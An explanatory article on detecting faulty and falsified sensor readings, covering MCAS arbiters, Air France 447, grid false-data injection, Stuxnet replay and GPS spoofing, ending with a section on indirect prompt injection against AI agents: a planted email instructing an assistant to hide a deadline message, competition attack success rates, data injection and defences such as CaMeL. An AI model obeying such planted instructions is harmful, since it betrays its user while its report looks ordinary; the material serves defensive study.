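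Two faults can also cancel out in the readings. Suppose the car's engine becomes twice as powerful while its speed sensor starts showing half the true speed. In a linear model, the reading still responds to the accelerator exactly as before, although the car is going twice as fast. Beard proved more generally that a change mathematically equivalent to describing the same state in different coordinates causes at most a temporary difference in the readings, so nobody can identify it from the commands and sensor outputs alone.

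In other cases the residual reveals a fault but not which sensor has it. A speed sensor that drifts upward by 0.1 m/s every second produces the same residuals as an accelerometer that reads 0.1 m/s² too low. With L at 0.5, both residuals settle at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 m/s. After five minutes the drifting speed sensor would read 30 m/s too high, but the residual would still be 0.2 m/s because the observer keeps correcting its estimate toward the false reading. A smaller gain would make the drift more visible, but it would also magnify the effect of accelerometer errors.

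The controller's own feedback can also hide a fault. With the same drifting sensor, cruise control gradually slows the car to keep the speed reading at its target. The reading would look normal, and the only evidence would be the slight deceleration that the accelerometer measures. If the engineers set the threshold high to allow for hills and accelerometer errors, the check will miss the fault. An attacker who knows the model can exploit the same weaknesses.

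### Synthetic air data

Aircraft designers use analytical redundancy to calculate airspeed and angle of attack without measuring them directly. The Boeing 787, for example, calculates a synthetic airspeed from the angle of attack, inertial measurements, the wing's lift characteristics and the aircraft's mass. In steady, level flight, lift equals weight:

½ρV²SC = mg

V = √(2mg / (ρSC))

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing area, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the angle of attack. Ice in the pressure probes that normally measure airspeed wouldn't affect the result, because the calculation doesn't use them. But if the computer's value for the mass is 10% too high, the calculated airspeed is about 5% too high, and a faulty angle-of-attack vane would also make it wrong.

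Engineers can calculate the angle of attack in two main ways. One combines the aircraft's velocity over the ground and its attitude with an estimate of the wind, which has to be good. The other works backwards from the lift coefficient and needs an accurate aerodynamic model of that aircraft type, which is hard to obtain for a cheap drone.

The monitors that Boeing has described for the new 737 MAX system are closer to plausibility checks than to a calculated angle that could replace the vane's reading. This is despite the system's legal name, which the FAA gives in the Federal Register (2025) as "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system".

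### SA-MCAS

Researchers at the University of Michigan have simulated how a calculated angle could be used on the 737 MAX. They began by comparing two versions of MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down on the Lion Air flight. The original could keep acting against the pilots, while the revised version acts once per event and lets them override it. In *Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?*, Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023) argued that neither MCAS nor the pilots should always have priority, since both sensors and pilots can be wrong. They proposed SA-MCAS (Semi-Autonomous MCAS), in which a program called an arbiter checks the sensor data before deciding whether MCAS may act.

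The first arbiter used linear relations between measurements that normally change together. The team simulated 1,158 flights and used 30% of them to fit the relations. To check a vane, the arbiter estimated pitch from the rate of climb or descent, confirmed that the measured pitch was normal, and then estimated the angle of attack from the pitch. It prevented every simulated sensor fault from causing a dangerous MCAS command.

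SA-MCAS was much less successful when the simulated pilot pulled the aircraft into a stall. It recovered 68 of these 180 flights, while the revised MCAS recovered none. Altitude made a large difference. SA-MCAS recovered none of the 36 flights in which the pull-up began at 80 seconds, but 28 of the 36 in which it began at 160 seconds, when the aircraft was higher. MCAS moves only the stabilizer, so it could not stop the pilot from pulling the nose up with the elevators.

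In a later version, *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, Curran and colleagues replaced the fitted relations with synthetic air data:

1. Calculate the angle of attack in two ways, from the aircraft's motion through the air and from its aerodynamics.
2. Keep the result only if the two calculations agree.
3. Accept the left vane's reading if it is close to the result. Otherwise, try the right vane.
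4. Let MCAS act only if an accepted reading indicates a stall. If neither vane passes, MCAS does nothing.

For example, if the two calculations gave 3.0° and 3.4°, and the left vane read 24° and the right vane 3°, the arbiter would use the right vane. The table gives the point at which each version began to fail in simulation.

| Test | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vane stuck at a false angle | 17° | no failure | no failure |
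| One vane with a constant offset | 13.9° | no failure | no failure |
| One vane drifting steadily | 1.5° per second | no failure | no failure |
| Pilot pitches up into a stall | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
| Pilot's delay before starting stall recovery | 5.6 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |

The extra 1.7 seconds could matter. According to Curran and colleagues, the FAA expects pilots to respond to a major failure within 3 seconds, but its training handbooks describe 4 seconds as common. SA-MCAS gained that time, and matched the original in the stall tests, because it could again act more than once, not because of the calculated angle itself. The sensor checks were meant to make repeated action safe.

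The sensor tests don't show an advantage over the revised MCAS either, since simply comparing the two vanes also handled every fault. A calculated angle should be most useful when both vanes are wrong by a similar amount, as with the frozen vanes on the two Airbuses. Curran and colleagues say that SA-MCAS can handle this case, but the faults in their reported stress tests affected only one vane.

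The simulation had other limits. The pilot was a script, and the team reconstructed both Boeing designs from public information. Their simulated Lion Air flight closely followed the real altitude record, but it used a vane error of about 15°, while the official report gives a difference of 21°. The team did not test combinations of sensor errors, or a faulty sensor together with a dangerous pilot. SA-MCAS generally could not save the aircraft when the pilot took more than 6 seconds to react.

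The arbiter's default of doing nothing guards against false activation but makes a missed stall more likely. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) argues that using both vanes to avoid a single point of failure has no clear meaning until designers decide which failure they want to prevent. MCAS should act when either vane shows a stall if missing one is the main danger, but only on readings that have passed a check if false activation is worse. Curran and colleagues took the second approach and set a narrow tolerance, accepting that MCAS would sometimes fail to act. In rough air, where the calculated angle is least accurate, such an arbiter could reject two working vanes during a real stall.

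## What happens after a fault is detected: Air France 447

After a computer rejects a sensor reading, it still has to choose what to do, and a poor choice can be as dangerous as the faulty reading. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) says the computers detected the problem with the airspeed readings within about two seconds, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a control mode with fewer protections. This contradicts a common account that the computers kept using false airspeeds. No display showed a false speed caused by icing for much more than a minute, and the aircraft could still fly normally when the pilots took over.

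### Three probes in the same cloud

A pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures total pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air plus the extra pressure from the aircraft's motion. Other sensors measure the surrounding, or static, pressure alone. The ratio of the two gives the Mach number M:

M = √(5 × ((total pressure / static pressure)^(2/7) − 1))

At Mach 0.8, the ratio of total to static pressure is about 1.52. If ice in the Pitot tube reduces it to 1.06, the computer calculates Mach 0.3. In the BEA's example of such a drop at 35,000 feet, the indicated airspeed falls from 272 to 97 knots, the altitude reads about 300 feet too low, and a 30-knot headwind appears as a 249-knot tailwind.

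The probes have heaters, but ice crystals in high clouds can enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The blockage usually clears in a minute or two. The A330 has three probes, and all three were in the same cloud, so the icing was a common-cause failure.

The flight control computers normally used the middle of the three speeds. If one speed was too far from the others, the computers rejected it and averaged the remaining two. If those two disagreed, the computers rejected both. Two probes that iced up together could have made the computers reject the correct reading from the third, as the frozen vanes did on the A321 near Bilbao. But the computers also checked whether the chosen speed had fallen by more than 30 knots in one second, and this check caught the fault on flight 447. Slowing down that fast takes at least 1.6 g, which an airliner doesn't reach in cruise.

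The computers then changed the control law, the set of rules that turns stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, they limit the angle of attack so the aircraft won't stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. In the version of alternate law that flight 447 entered, the stick worked much as before in pitch but controlled roll more directly, and the angle-of-attack limit was gone, leaving only a stall warning. The aircraft also did not naturally lower its nose as it slowed, so with too little thrust it could stall without any pull on the stick.

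### From 2:10:05 to the sea

The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The less experienced one was flying. Times in the table are UTC.

| Time | Recorded airspeed | Flying pilot's inputs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | left display starts falling from about 275 to 60 knots | takes control, pulls back and left | rolls 8.4° to the right |
| 2:10:16 | left and standby displays both wrong | keeps pulling back, with large roll inputs | nose rises to 11°, aircraft climbs |
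| 2:10:36 | left correct again at 223 knots, standby still wrong | has pushed forward, but not enough | about 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 2:10:51 | left correct, standby wrong | full thrust, pulls back | continuous stall warning begins |
| About 2:11:06 | all displays agree, 185 knots | keeps pulling back | nears its peak of 38,000 feet |
| Just after 2:11:42 | all recorded speeds invalid | stick fully left and back | falling at 10,000 feet a minute, warning stops |
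| About 2:12:17 | speeds soon valid again | pushes forward | angle of attack decreases, warning returns |
| 2:14:28 | n/a | n/a | hits the sea |

BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) reports that the aircraft's climb rate reached 7,000 feet a minute before dropping to 700. Climbing a height h without extra thrust reduces the square of the speed by 2gh. At this aircraft's speed, a climb of 3,000 feet reduces the speed by about a sixth, before accounting for drag.

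The aircraft climbed because the pilot pulled back on the stick, not as a direct result of the ice. In the BEA's simulation of the first 50 seconds without pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The reason he pulled back so far, and kept doing so, remains uncertain, though surprise and the effort of controlling the roll probably contributed. He may also have been trying to regain height, because the iced probes had made his altimeter show a loss of about 300 feet. The computers had rejected the airspeeds, but his display still showed an altitude calculated from the same bad pressure.

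The other pilot tried to help by switching the right-hand display from the second air data unit to the third. The second unit was about to recover, but the third unit's probe was still blocked, so the switch left the flying pilot with a false speed reading for longer.

### A stall warning that stopped in the stall

In alternate law, the stall warning sounds when:

highest valid angle of attack > threshold for the current Mach number

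The stall warning threshold falls as Mach number rises, and at Mach 0.8 it is only about 1.5° above the normal cruising angle of attack. The ice made all three measured Mach numbers too low, which raised the threshold to about 10°. As a result, a warning that should have lasted several seconds sounded as two fragments of less than a second each, and the second pilot asked, "What is that?"

If all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, the computers marked every angle of attack as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The designers did this to prevent false warnings, because a vane needs enough airflow to give a reliable angle. But in a deep stall, the air comes from far below the nose, so forward-facing probes measure much less than the aircraft's real speed.

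| Situation | Measured airspeeds | Angle of attack | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall begins | above 60 knots | about 6°, valid | sounds |
| Deep stall, nose held up | all below 60 knots | over 40°, marked invalid | silent |
| Pilot lowers the nose | at least one above 60 knots | still over 35°, valid | sounds |
| Pilot raises the nose again | all below 60 knots | marked invalid | silent |

The stall warning restarted when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, and stopped when he pulled back. The BEA counted ten restarts after 2:11:45 and found at least two occasions when the pilot seemed to respond by pulling back. By then it was probably too late to recover. The crew had a better opportunity during the continuous warning that began at 2:10:51 and lasted 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.

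The aircraft had other evidence of the stall. At the end of the recording its ground speed was 107 knots and it was descending at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, it was moving at about 152 knots along a path 45° below the horizon. With the nose 16° up, the calculation from the previous section gives:

angle of attack ≈ 16° − (−45°) = 61°

A 15-knot wind would change the result by only about 4°. In flight, three airspeed readings below 60 knots mean the probes are blocked or the aircraft is in serious trouble, and neither is a good reason to silence a stall warning. The BEA recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

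### Information that disappeared with the bad readings

The pilots received no message that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The cockpit's failure display instead listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. The display also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. Later the pilot reduced thrust to idle and said he had the impression of "speed".

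The stall-speed marker also disappeared from the airspeed scale because the computers could no longer calculate that speed. The A330 had no angle-of-attack display for pilots, so nothing on the instruments specifically confirmed the spoken stall warning. An altitude alert added to the noise for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

The flight director, which shows a pilot where to steer with two bars on the main display, was also misleading. The bars disappeared when fewer than two air data units were valid and returned automatically about a second after two units agreed. They had originally guided the aircraft to hold its altitude. After the interruption they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, which matched what the aircraft was already doing, and later a climb of 1,400. The pilot's mistaken climb had apparently set the new target.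 The BEA thought he probably followed the bars at times, but could not be certain.

Agreement between two airspeed readings was also weak evidence that the fault had gone. In two of 13 other airspeed incidents that the BEA studied, an autopilot came back on while two readings agreed but were both wrong. In 2010 the European regulator told crews to wait until the readings had been credible for 30 seconds before reconnecting the autopilot.

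### Who was responsible?

The BEA investigates accidents to improve safety and doesn't assign blame. It listed the causes as the icing of the airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnection, followed by the pilots' unsuitable inputs, the procedure they didn't use and the stall they didn't recognise. It attributed the crew's actions partly to poor displays, a lack of high-altitude training and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. Air France was already replacing the probes and had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. The airline, Airbus and the authorities had considered the risk acceptable partly because a procedure for unreliable airspeed existed, but nobody had identified how often crews failed to use it.

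The courts disagreed about how to treat that history. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reported that prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but appealed so that the case could go through the full appeals process.

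On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding them "solely and entirely responsible". The judges found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines' crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train and inform its pilots adequately. They did not rule out pilot errors, but the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions.

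Danièle Lamy, who leads the victims' association and lost a son in the crash, said justice had "absolutely been done" (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). The French pilots' union SNPL also welcomed the ruling in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026). Airbus (2026) expressed sympathy for the families but objected that the ruling contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. Claims Journal reported that Airbus and Air France both said they would appeal to the Cour de Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews points of law and does not retry the facts.

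"Solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account, in which the pilots' inputs turned a brief instrument fault into a stall. The companies can also point to the crews in the 13 other incidents, who kept control without applying the procedure. But those crews weren't doing what the safety plan relied on. The appeal court was right to treat the pilots' reactions as part of the system that the companies had designed and trained people to use. A court still has to decide whether different training would have saved this flight, and the evidence for that is indirect.

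### Five ways to continue without a reading

Flight 447's systems used several kinds of fallback at once.

| Fallback | Example on flight 447 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the function | autopilot disconnects | the aircraft still needs flying |
| Hold the last value | thrust locks at its current setting | the last setting may be unsuitable |
| Use a default | controls assume a speed of 330 knots | the default may be wrong for the situation |
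| Continue with less authority | alternate law | some protections disappear |
| Hand over to a person | pilots take control | they may not understand the situation |

Stopping is a suitable response to a fault when inaction is safe. A thermostat can usually switch off a boiler, but an aircraft in flight always needs either control input or a stable condition to remain in.

How well holding the last value works depends on when the fault happens. The automatic thrust had just reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly, so it locked the engines at about 84% of their reference fan speed, when level flight needed 95%. The pilot released the lock after about 13 seconds. If the fault had happened a few seconds earlier or later, the held setting might have been much better. Qantas 72 was safe while its computers held the last good angle of attack, and was in danger once they stopped.

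A default value should be chosen so that, if it is wrong, the error is in the less dangerous direction. The A330's default airspeed of 330 knots hardly changed how the aircraft handled. The stall warning had a worse default. When there was no valid Mach number, it used the high threshold meant for slow flight, which delays the warning in cruise. The cruise threshold would have been safer at altitude, although it would have caused more false alarms at low speed.

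Reducing a computer's authority can limit the harm it does, as when the redesigned MCAS was restricted to acting once per event. In alternate law, though, the computer could no longer stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft, which could be a fatal mistake.

Another possible fallback was to keep the wings level and hold a known pitch and thrust. That doesn't require an airspeed reading, and the gyroscopes still worked. Airbus's procedure called for the crew to do much the same by hand, starting with a pitch of about 5° in cruise and then using a table for more exact settings. A computer could have held those settings while the pilots worked out what had failed. It would still have needed reliable attitude readings and a way to detect whether the aircraft was losing height or speed.

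### Why a sudden handover can fail

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a person can be a poor backup for an automatic system. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operators also get less practice at the task, and people are bad at watching closely for long periods when almost nothing happens.

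A person who takes over a process suddenly lacks the current picture of its behavior that comes from controlling it by hand, and has to build that picture while already making decisions. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training its operators.

Much of this fits flight 447. The co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed. They had practised approaching a stall in a simulator at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. At the handover, a gust rolled the aircraft, the controls behaved differently from usual, and the flying pilot didn't know why the autopilot had stopped. The second pilot began reading failure messages before the flying pilot had stabilised the flight path, so nobody was monitoring the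 climb properly.

Bainbridge's argument doesn't explain everything, because other crews with little practice coped with similar failures, mostly staying within about a thousand feet of their altitude. Like the perfect record of Boeing's vane monitors, those successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, since a handover that fails one time in 20 would still succeed 13 times in a row about half the time. An incident in 2003 had also shown the danger, when both pilots of a TAM A330 pulled back after at least two probes iced up. The nose rose to 13° and the stall warning sounded several times, but the pilots pushed forward and recovered.

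On flight 447, the pilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and they spent much of that time trying to work out what the computers had already detected. A better handover would keep the aircraft stable for as long as possible, name the failed input and show which instruments the crew can still trust. The BEA recommended adding surprise to pilots' training and studying a dedicated warning for such faults. An AI agent that abstains can create the same difficulty if it hands a half-finished task to someone who hasn't been following it.

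## Deliberately falsified readings

Ice on Air France 447's probes made the measured airspeed fall faster than an airliner can slow down, so a simple check caught the fault. Someone falsifying the airspeed could have lowered the reading gradually and passed the same check. Most defences against accidental faults work because wrong readings look unusual, but an attacker who knows the check can choose readings that look normal.

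Voting among sensors is vulnerable too, because it relies on faults seldom agreeing. If three sensors fail independently, with errors spread evenly between −10 and +10, the chance that all three errors fall within 0.5 of each other is about 1 in 540. But "fraud is different from faults", as Bhatti and Humphreys write in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, and an attacker who controls the sensors can make them agree every time.

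### False data that fits the model

The control centre of a power grid collects readings from meters across the network and uses them to estimate the grid's state, such as the voltage angle at each junction. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, a longer version of their 2009 conference paper, showed that false readings can change this estimate without setting off the usual alarm. They used a linear model:

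z = Hx + e

- z is the list of meter readings.
- x is the state of the grid.
- H is a matrix that describes how each reading depends on the state. It comes from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.
- e is the measurement error.

The computer finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂. If the overall residual is above a threshold, the alarm goes off.

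Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the meters appear to show:

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

These are the readings that honest meters would give if the true state were x + c. The estimate therefore shifts by c, and the residual stays the same:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

In the simplest example, three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity, whose true value is about 10. Every entry in H is then 1, and the best estimate is the average of the three readings. The overall residual is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each reading and that average.

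| Change | Readings | Estimate | Differences from estimate | Overall residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 | 10.0 | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 2 added to one meter | 11.9, 10.0, 10.1 | 10.67 | 1.23, −0.67, −0.57 | 1.51 |
| 2 added to two meters | 11.9, 12.0, 10.1 | 11.33 | 0.57, 0.67, −1.23 | 1.51 |
| 2 added to all three | 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 | 12.0 | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the computer detects a problem when one or two of the three meters give false readings, but not when all three do. If two readings are false, removing the one that fits worst would discard the only correct one, as ordinary voting would.

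Meters in a real grid measure different quantities, so an attacker needs to tamper with only those whose readings depend on the part of the grid's state they want to falsify. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of a grid with 1,122 meters, tampering with ten was enough in most cases to give one chosen state variable a specific false value.

The attack is still difficult to carry out. The attacker has to know H, which normally only the control centre knows and which changes whenever maintenance or a breakdown alters the grid. They also have to alter the readings of meters that are often in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that their linear model is inaccurate for large grids, which could limit the attack's effect on those grids.

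Residual checks can also fail with a more accurate model. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that false readings can pass these checks if they satisfy the nonlinear equations for alternating current.

### Replayed readings at Natanz

Attackers can also get consistent false readings by recording real ones. Stuxnet was malicious software that targeted the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that it contained two attacks. The earlier one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges to stress their rotors. It first recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack, so the operators' screens and any software alarms received normal values. The plant's own control program kept running on the false readings,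 but its commands no longer had any effect.

The replayed values would pass a range check, and they would agree with each other because they came from the same 21 seconds of normal operation. Only their timing was wrong, as with the touchdown signal that Mars Polar Lander's software probably stored. A test for exact repetition could expose such a short loop, since the noise in real readings doesn't repeat. The test would have to run on separate equipment with its own connection to the sensors, because the malicious code sat inside the controller, between the incoming signals and the normal program.

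Many accounts wrongly attribute the replay to the second attack, which changed the rotors' speed. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The second attack was cruder. It suspended the normal control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating, and any screen that displayed them would have continued to show the last normal values. The effect was the same as a stuck sensor, and it was hard to notice because the rotors normally run at a constant speed. It is unclear how much damage either attack did.

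### False satellite signals at sea

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite radio signals. Civil GPS signals have no encryption or authentication and their format is public, so a transmitter can imitate, or "spoof", them. Bhatti and Humphreys used spoofed signals to control the course of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the crew's knowledge. Their university, UT Austin, says they wanted to measure how difficult such an attack is and how easily the sensors on the bridge could reveal it. According to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*, the yacht was out of sight of land, and the changes of course were too subtle for even the forewarned crew to detect.

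Ships usually carry a second GPS receiver, but the same false signal reaches both. Dead reckoning is a better check, because it estimates the ship's position from its last known location, compass heading and speed through the water. But it does not account for currents, which can carry a ship sideways without changing its heading or speed through the water. If the false GPS position drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the drift looks to the crew like an ordinary current of about one knot. The autopilot steers against this apparent current, and after an hour the ship is 1.8 km off course while the display shows it on the planned route.

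Bhatti and Humphreys concluded that even the best combination of compass, speed sensor and a model of the ship's motion could not reliably detect a subtle attack before the ship was dangerously far off course. Comparing radar echoes from the coast with a chart is a stronger check, but radar reaches about 20 km at most. Tides and imprecise charts also often cause mismatches in normal conditions, so many crews don't trust the comparison.

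A remedy that works for a fault can be useless against an attack. In 1995, the cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose, and the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. The ship drifted 31 km off its route and ran aground near Nantucket. Afterwards, bridge equipment gave clearer warnings of a lost signal, and backup receivers became standard. Neither change helps against spoofing, because the receivers never lose the signal and both show the same false position.

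When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote their paper, there were no confirmed reports of malicious spoofing. It has since become common enough that researchers at Georgia Tech identified 22 areas where it is concentrated, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

### How many false sources can a system survive?

If the attacker controls only some of the sensors, a computer may still be able to work out the true state. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) calculated how many false sensors a linear system can tolerate when the attacker can make them show any value, and the number is always less than half. If two of four sensors read 10 and the other two read 12, either pair could be false, and no calculation can show which. A computer can correct at most one false sensor out of three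 or four, and two out of five or six.

The sensors don't all have to measure the same thing, because the model of the system links their readings over time. Correcting falsified readings from q sensors is possible exactly when any two different starting states would produce different unfalsified readings on more than 2q sensors. If the readings differed on only 2q sensors, an attacker could falsify the readings from q of them and make the data fit both states equally well.

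Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems can reach the maximum. "Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, and practical designs can easily be exceptions. Suppose a car has two position sensors and three speed sensors. Two starting positions 100 metres apart would give different readings on the position sensors but the same readings on the speed sensors. Correcting one false sensor requires the readings to differ on more than two sensors, so the car can't correct even one false position sensor, although it has five sensors.

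The result assumes that the computer has an exact linear model of the system and that the readings contain no ordinary noise. It also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout the calculation, which is reasonable if taking over a new sensor is slow. The best method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data, but this can take too long to be practical when there are many sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of suspect sensors, though it may correct fewer attacks.

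The limit is stricter when several computers have to agree, because a hostile computer can send different values to different machines, while a false sensor wired to one computer can give it only one value at a time. In the early 1980s, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that reaching agreement despite f hostile computers takes at least 3f + 1 computers in total if the messages carry no signatures. The problem is known as Byzantine agreement, after their story of generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

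Three computers can't reliably agree on a reading if one of them falsifies the values it sends. Suppose A sends a reading of 5 to B and 12 to C. When B and C exchange the values they received, C reports 12. B can't determine whether A sent two different values or C falsified its report.

Adding a fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send each other the value each received from A, and each takes the majority of its three values.

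| Liar | A sends to B, C, D | Values the honest receivers compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 12, 5 | 5, 12 and 5 | all choose 5 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5 and whatever C reports | B and D choose 5 |

If A sends three different values, the others all end up with the same three and can use an agreed default. The proof assumes that messages arrive on time and that each computer can identify the sender of each message. With signatures that nobody can forge, three computers are enough to handle one that sends false values, because C can show B the 12 that A signed. If A accurately reports a reading from a faulty sensor, all the computers will still agree on the wrong number.

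### Authentication, protected sensors and test signals

The checksums in car messages detect accidental damage, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate a valid one for a false message. Authentication adds a code calculated with a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce a valid code. If the code also covers a counter or the time, a receiver can reject an old message that is resent. Military GPS signals are designed to be unpredictable, which makes them much harder to imitate than civil ones.

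A valid authentication code, like a checksum, doesn't show that the reading is true. Authentication between the sensors and the controller would not have stopped the replay at Natanz, because the malware was already inside the controller. Someone can also record a genuine satellite signal and rebroadcast it a moment later. The signal is still authentic, but the delay changes the position the receiver calculates.

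Defenders can also guard some sensors so well that an attacker can't change their readings. For a grid with m meters and n state variables, Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who can alter more than m − n meters can always find a change that leaves the residual the same. The defender therefore has to protect at least n meters, chosen so that their readings alone determine the whole state. In the three-meter example n is 1, so one protected meter is enough to expose any false shift. The computer also has to be programmed to treat that meter as protected, or it may discard its reading as the outlier. A network with 300 junctions has roughly 300 state variables, so it would need hundreds of protected meters.

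Test signals help detect replayed sensor readings. The controller adds small, random changes to its commands and checks whether the sensors show their effect. For example, a thermostat could switch the boiler off for two minutes at unpredictable times. A working thermometer would then show a slight dip that a recording of yesterday's temperatures would lack. Each test makes the control a little worse, and if the dip is small compared with the noise, the thermostat needs many tests to distinguish live readings from a recording. An attacker who can see the commands and has a good model of the house could evade the tests by adding the expected dip to the false readings.

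### Tool outputs that contain instructions

A hostile website or service can give an AI agent false information that is just as consistent. Suppose a catalogue has 40 samples, 25 from tumours and 15 from healthy tissue, and a hostile service doubles every count. It returns 80, 50 and 30, which still add up. A program that checks whether counts fit together, such as SilentGuard, can't detect this kind of falsification. The agent would need at least one count from a source the attacker doesn't control.

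A web page can include a sentence telling an AI agent to do something else, and the agent may obey it. A thermostat doesn't have this weakness, since a false temperature can mislead it about the room but can't change its target from 21 °C to 30 °C. The attack is known as indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the instruction comes from material the agent reads during its work, not from the user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) traces the problem to a basic weakness of language models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text in their input. Agents are especially exposed because they routinely read web pages, emails and database records.

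For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition to measure the risk. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

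The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact rates are out of date.

Even a 0.5% success rate is high if an attacker can try repeatedly. 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the competition made attacks easier than they usually are in practice, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

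Attackers can use false data, rather than inserted instructions, to make an AI agent take actions its user didn't intend. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes data that imitates information the agent trusts, such as a label showing where a piece of text came from. A filter that looks only for commands may let this data through.

### Keeping data separate from instructions

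Developers can train models to give more weight to trusted instructions than to other text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. A stronger approach is to put the restrictions in ordinary code outside the model, where persuasive text has no effect on them.

In 2025, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, a design that divides an agent's work between two models. One reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, without seeing any untrusted content. The other reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it, such as a name or a date, but can't call tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any tool call that would break a security rule.

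Suppose a user asks an agent protected by CaMeL to send meeting notes to a colleague, whose address is in the notes. An instruction hidden in the notes to send other files can't add a step to the agent's program, because the model that wrote the program never read the notes. If an attacker has changed the address, the software can trace it to an untrusted document and require the user's approval before sending anything. But if the attacker has changed the date of the next meeting, the colleague will receive the wrong date. CaMeL prevents untrusted text from giving the agent new commands, but it can't verify that the text is true.

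Researchers have often tested defences against prompt injection on fixed collections of attacks. None of these attacks takes the defence into account, so this is like testing a residual check only with random faults. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that twelve defences that rely on the model looked strong in such tests, until attackers who knew how the defences worked broke them with success rates above 90%. Tests of defences outside the model had used the same kind of fixed collection.

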